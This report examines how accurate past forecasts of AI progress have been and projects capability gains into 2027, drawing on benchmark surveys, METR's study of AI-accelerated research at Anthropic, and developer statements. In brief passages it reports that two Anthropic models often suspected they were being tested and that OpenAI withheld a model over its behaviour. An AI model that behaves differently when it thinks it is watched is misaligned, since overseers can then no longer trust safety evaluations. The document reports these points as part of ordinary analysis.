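Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts made two other mistakes. Some said the tasks were hard but did not work out what the existing trend implied. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of unwelcome attention. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried.

The choice of forecasters matters less than one might expect. Most of AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These respondents predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions but not overall, and members of the public did much worse than both.

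Combining forecasts improves accuracy, at least up to a point. Prieto found no gain in accuracy as the number of forecasters on a question rose from about 25 to 100. When the company Recall asked over 150,000 people about GPT-5, they were right about as often as someone who always bet on GPT-5 to win. A company forecasting next year's models would probably learn more from 25 careful people with correct starting values than from thousands of casual guesses.

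**Longer forecasts** have not always been less accurate, even though more can change in three years than in one. Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those under a year. In 2021, the Hypermind contestants forecast a MATH score of 52% for June 2025, and the best score had already reached 94.8% by the end of 2024. But their forecast for less than a year ahead was also off by nearly 38 points.

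A forecast's accuracy can depend more on whether a new method appears than on how many months ahead the forecast is made. Minerva and o3 each raised the best score on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20 points at once. A forecast made a week before such a result may be less accurate than a two-year forecast made a week after it.

Accuracy also depends on **what people are forecasting**, because benchmarks have clearer trends than effects on the wider world. AI Digest's respondents predicted about half the revenue that the companies achieved, and more than three times the actual level of public concern. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which Epoch AI counts as having happened. They correctly expected models to struggle to invent new kinds of weapon, but underestimated how much a model could help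 someone with basic training.

Forecasting errors about benchmarks and about the wider world don't always go in the same direction. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark score for 2025 but underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. She still came third of the 421 people in the survey. Her accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to predictions of how many companies will buy the next model, or vice versa.

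### Do forecasters always underestimate progress?

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI and sometimes overestimated it. Their forecasts were too low for MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, Cybench, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue. But the full record contains too many overestimates to support the claim, common among people who follow AI, that forecasters always underestimate it.

AI Digest's respondents and the AI Futures Project both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The Metaculus crowd overestimated growth in computing power. In 2022, forecasters overestimated how well models would resist images designed to fool them. The benchmark for this was the only one of Steinhardt's four that measured reliability under attack.

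Bold public predictions are often too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several for that year. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human, which the review rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous math problem with a million-dollar reward, and none did. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, and he would have lost.

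Other predictions are wrong in ways unrelated to the pace of progress. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay from 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. The one clear failure was a prediction that freely available models would fade away.

Underestimates may seem more common than they are because, on some benchmarks, they can be much larger than overestimates. In 2021, the best MATH score was 6.9% and the forecast was 12.7%. A record score normally can't go down, so the forecast could be at most six points too high, but it could be up to 87 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the best score was 55% and respondents predicted 88%, so they could be up to 33 points too high but at most 12 too low.

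Researchers often introduce benchmarks that current models almost completely fail, so many forecasts start near the bottom of the scale, where scores have much more room to rise than to fall. A forecaster facing a new test with a best score of 5% should therefore leave far more room above the median forecast than below it. Once the best score is 70% or 80%, the larger risk is predicting that models will get near the top score sooner than they do.

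## What do forecasters and developers expect from the next models?

If progress continues at the pace of the past two years, the best model of November 2027 will be about as far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra as GPT-6 Astra was ahead of GPT-5. OpenAI and Anthropic expect a larger gain, partly because they now use their models to help build the next ones. Some sceptics also expect fast progress in programming and mathematics but doubt that it will spread to most other work.

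### Forecasts that are still open

In January, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project asked people to forecast how AI would progress during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Some of the answers can't be scored until the year is over.

The article suggests that AI may be on track to outperform people at every mental task by 2030, the median date given by respondents to the 2025 survey, because their benchmark predictions were about right. The article calls this reasoning naive, and it is weak, because respondents who gave later dates predicted benchmark results about equally well.

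Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has forecast a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder", which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 people in the 2025 survey, but he did worst on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, because he expected faster progress than happened. RE-Bench is probably the survey's closest benchmark to the automated coder, so his date for the coder may be too early as well.

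The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 20 April to 11 May, with questions about METR's 80% time horizon.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

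The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, on 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which nearly matched the panel's forecasts for the whole year. The survey closed three days later.

The forecasts for eight hours also look too late. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which is about six months at AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months and about nine at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days. Counting from May, a model would reach eight hours by February 2027 at either rate. Most panelists probably answered before they knew about Mythos Preview, but even starting from 1.5 hours, progress at the slower rate would reach eight hours in 2027. The median expert must have expected a sharp slowdown or not extrapolated the trend.

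It may be hard to tell who was right. If β is one in METR's formula, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 32 hours, which is twice as long as METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

The panel also forecast AGI under a demanding definition. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047.

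These dates may be consistent with Kokotajlo's, because a company could stop needing software engineers many years before AI outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and head teachers at nearly everything they do on a computer or in conversation.

### What developers say

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". He also called recent progress surprisingly slow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The article suggests he is probably confident because GPT-5.5 could be the base for a new series of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for o1 and o3.

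Pachocki also promised "pretty significant" improvements in the short term, and OpenAI delivered them. Between July and November, its best score on the ECI rose by 12 points, which would take almost ten months at the usual rate. His medium-term promise has no number or date, so nobody can show that it is wrong. He has a reason to make it, since customers are more likely to stay with OpenAI if they expect its next model to be much better.

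OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The company wants this system to advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend).

In June, Anthropic made a more testable prediction in *When AI builds itself*, saying that if the trend held, AI systems could be able to do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Progress would not have to accelerate for this to happen. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, and two working weeks is 15 times as long. A model would reach a two-week horizon in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every 4.2 months, and in December 2027 if it doubled every 196 days.

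But those dates are for a 50% success rate. For 80%, the same calculation starting from Mythos Preview gives early 2028 at the faster rate and late 2028 at the slower one. An employer who expects models to do weeks-long tasks reliably in 2027 will probably be disappointed.

The November announcements mostly described what the new models had already done. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic chose these examples while preparing to sell shares to the public, and they don't show how often the models fail at similar work.

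Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any of Anthropic's other recent models, which makes it harder to judge how they will behave in real use. Anthropic's one forecast about future models, quoted in Macedonian in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, is that this problem will grow as models become more capable. If it does, good results in safety tests will be weaker evidence about the next models than about these two.

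### The case for fast but narrow progress

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagrees with researchers who expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) suggests that these researchers are impressed by how quickly models are improving at engineering. He agrees that models are improving quickly there, and expects that within a few years they will be superhuman at running programs across thousands of chips.

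His reason is that much of this work is easy to check. An engineer can measure how many tokens a chip processes per second or what each answer costs, and an agent can keep trying changes until those measurements improve. Lambert thinks AI could automate some pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of data and model design for models like today's. He also expects the cost of a given level of intelligence to fall almost exponentially.

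He doesn't think this will make the models very different in nature. Faster experiments help researchers test ideas, but someone still has to think of good ones. His forecast allows that models may never become superhuman at economically valuable work outside mathematics and coding.

Lambert's view is compatible with a steep rise on the ECI, since most benchmarks have answers a computer can check. A model that outperformed experienced people at running a sales team or negotiating a merger would be better evidence against him. He does expect models to find many connections between distant fields of science, because they can read far more papers than any person. He isn't sure whether that would begin a new era of discovery or just speed up the current one.

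Lambert sells newsletter subscriptions, but he has less to gain from any particular forecast than a company that sells models. Some other researchers go further. The Decoder reports that a growing number consider the large laboratories' approach to language models a dead end and want new designs.

### A simple forecast for 2027

In late November 2026, the best public models scored about 174 on the ECI. The top score has recently risen by 14 to 16 points a year. At that rate, it will be 181 or 182 in late May 2027 and between 188 and 190 in late November 2027.

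If a five-point gain still corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, the best model in May would complete tasks nearly three times as long as today's, and the best one in November about eight times as long, give or take a factor of two.

Progress has been less steady than these narrow ranges imply. The best score started the year at 154 and would have reached about 168 by late November at 15 points a year. It is now about six points above that. Five of those six points come from GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the best score by eight points in 11 weeks, when the trend would have added three.

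| Assumption | Late May 2027 | Late November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The best score falls back to the line from January | 175 | 183 |
| 14 points a year from now | 181 | 188 |
| 16 points a year from now | 182 | 190 |
| The pace of 2026 (about 22 points a year) | 185 | 196 |
| Twice the old pace (30 points a year) | 189 | 204 |

The score can gain a six-point lead over the trend in a year and then lose it, so a sensible range for May is six points wider at each end, or 175 to 188. The trend has more time to change by November, so the margin is eight points at each end, which gives 180 to 198. These margins are a judgement based mainly on one unusual year, and they would be too narrow if the old pace doubled.

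The forecast is for the best public model from any company, so a cheap model released in May, such as a GPT-6.3 Sol, could score well below 175.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence for a faster pace comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main conclusion, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

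METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

The figure of 1.4 is probably the most useful for predicting the best public model. Multiplying it by the usual 15 points a year gives 21, close to the pace of 2026. A forecaster who takes METR's findings seriously should therefore lean towards the fourth row of the table, which gives 185 in May and 196 in November.

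METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work.

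Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by Cotra (2026), explains how such a large number could still fit with a mere doubling of progress:

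1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute supplies between a third and a half of normal progress and keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, the amount of work has to grow by the square of the improvement. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the increase at four to nine times.
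3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

The shares in the first step reproduce Cotra's figures, and different shares would change the result considerably. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra says naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi relays a milder forecast from Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could nearly automate it by the end of that year.

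Neither extrapolation is a good basis for planning on its own, because it is hard to tell where a trend will stop when it has lasted only about a year. But they show why the upper end of a forecast should be far above the middle. Forecasters have already had to revise their estimates. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O’Shei (2026) objects that faster programming doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run. Suppose a test of a new training method takes ten days, six for people to prepare and analyse it and four for computers to run it. If AI makes the human part ten times as fast, the whole test takes 4.6 days, about half the original time. Even if the human part becomes 100 times as fast, the test takes just over four days.

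METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in methods, computers or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, since its understanding changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended those cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits if investors believe it has a lead that outsiders cannot examine.

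OpenAI shows signs of similar progress. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). However, OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a rating is much weaker evidence than a measured change in the pace of development.

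### Chips and power

A shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress, but probably not by much within a year. If training compute accounts for between a third and a half of normal progress, halving the growth in compute would cut the annual gain on the ECI from 15 points to between 11 and 12.5. The forecast for November 2027 would fall by three or four points, which is less than the margin for ordinary deviations.

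A shortage would do more damage if it also limited experiments. O'Shei expects faster researchers to increase demand for cluster time, power and clean data, since testing each idea requires all three. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas and the same computers would have to leave most of those ideas untested.

Better software can make up for some of the missing hardware. Lambert says companies have often cut the cost of running a model by 10% to 30% after announcing its price, and he expects AI agents to bring chips close to their maximum output in a few years. But he expects cheaper models to increase total demand for computing, because people will find more uses for them. Developers would then have to keep choosing between serving customers and training the next model.

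### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its behaviour, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The best model a company sells is therefore not always the best it has trained, so forecasters need to specify which one they are predicting.

METR's study is a rare source of information about unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. One of them may have become Fable 5.2, which came out four days after the study. The acceleration is harder to see without these models, and thezvi says that someone looking only at public ones could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

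At the usual rate of progress, withholding a model for three months keeps the best public score about four points lower during that time. The next release may then bring the missing gains all at once. GPT-6.2 Astra scored eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and part of that gain could come from improvements that OpenAI had intended for GPT-6.1. Safety decisions can therefore make public progress more uneven without slowing research, which makes a forecast for a single month riskier than one for a whole year.

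Pausing training would have a more lasting effect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers. In the month after Amodei's appeal, METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace.

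Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In the document it filed before selling shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

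McCandlish has promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands, along with new steps on safety and security. If those steps include longer testing, Anthropic could release its next flagship model later than its recent pace suggests.

### Planning a product around an unseen model

A company building on these models can count on lower prices more safely than on any particular new ability. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's November models, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from 11 weeks earlier. In Artificial Analysis's results, Sol cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for Astra.

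A business that runs 10,000 such tasks a month would have had its monthly bill fall from $62,400 to $10,100. A product that loses a little money on every customer today could become profitable within a few months, so it may be worth building before then. The risk is that two models with the same overall score can differ on the one task the product depends on, and only the company's own tests will reveal the difference.

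OpenAI and Anthropic also build products with their models, and they describe two ways of using a new release. OpenAI calls Sol "our go-to model for everyday work" and recommends Astra for the hardest projects. A product can likewise send routine requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, and replace either when a better one comes out.

StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 to return to jobs that had previously been impractical, such as moving one product's code from Python to Rust, which made it more stable and 26 times as fast. Anthropic was advertising the model, but other companies can copy the approach with little effort by keeping a list of jobs that current models fail at, with a test for each, and trying them all again on the day a new model appears.

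Of the jobs that models can't yet do, those that are easiest to check will probably become possible first. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that models can handle software tasks of this kind about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests, whereas the author had expected them to be only four times as long. Builders who want to benefit early from the next model could therefore write good automatic tests for their work while they wait.

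Whether a customer can use a model sometimes depends on changes unrelated to its intelligence. Denar.mk reports that Fable 5.2 can be used under policies that forbid suppliers from keeping a customer's data, which had long been an obstacle for many companies. For a bank with such a policy, this could matter more than a ten-point gain on the ECI.

Lambert thinks the industry's main difficulty is now working out how to direct agents and deliver them to users. He cites Meta's Muse agent as a product whose value comes from understanding how agents work rather than from having the most capable model. If he is right, people building agents can do much of the useful work before the next model exists, by learning which tasks customers will hand over, what information the agent needs and when it should stop for their input.
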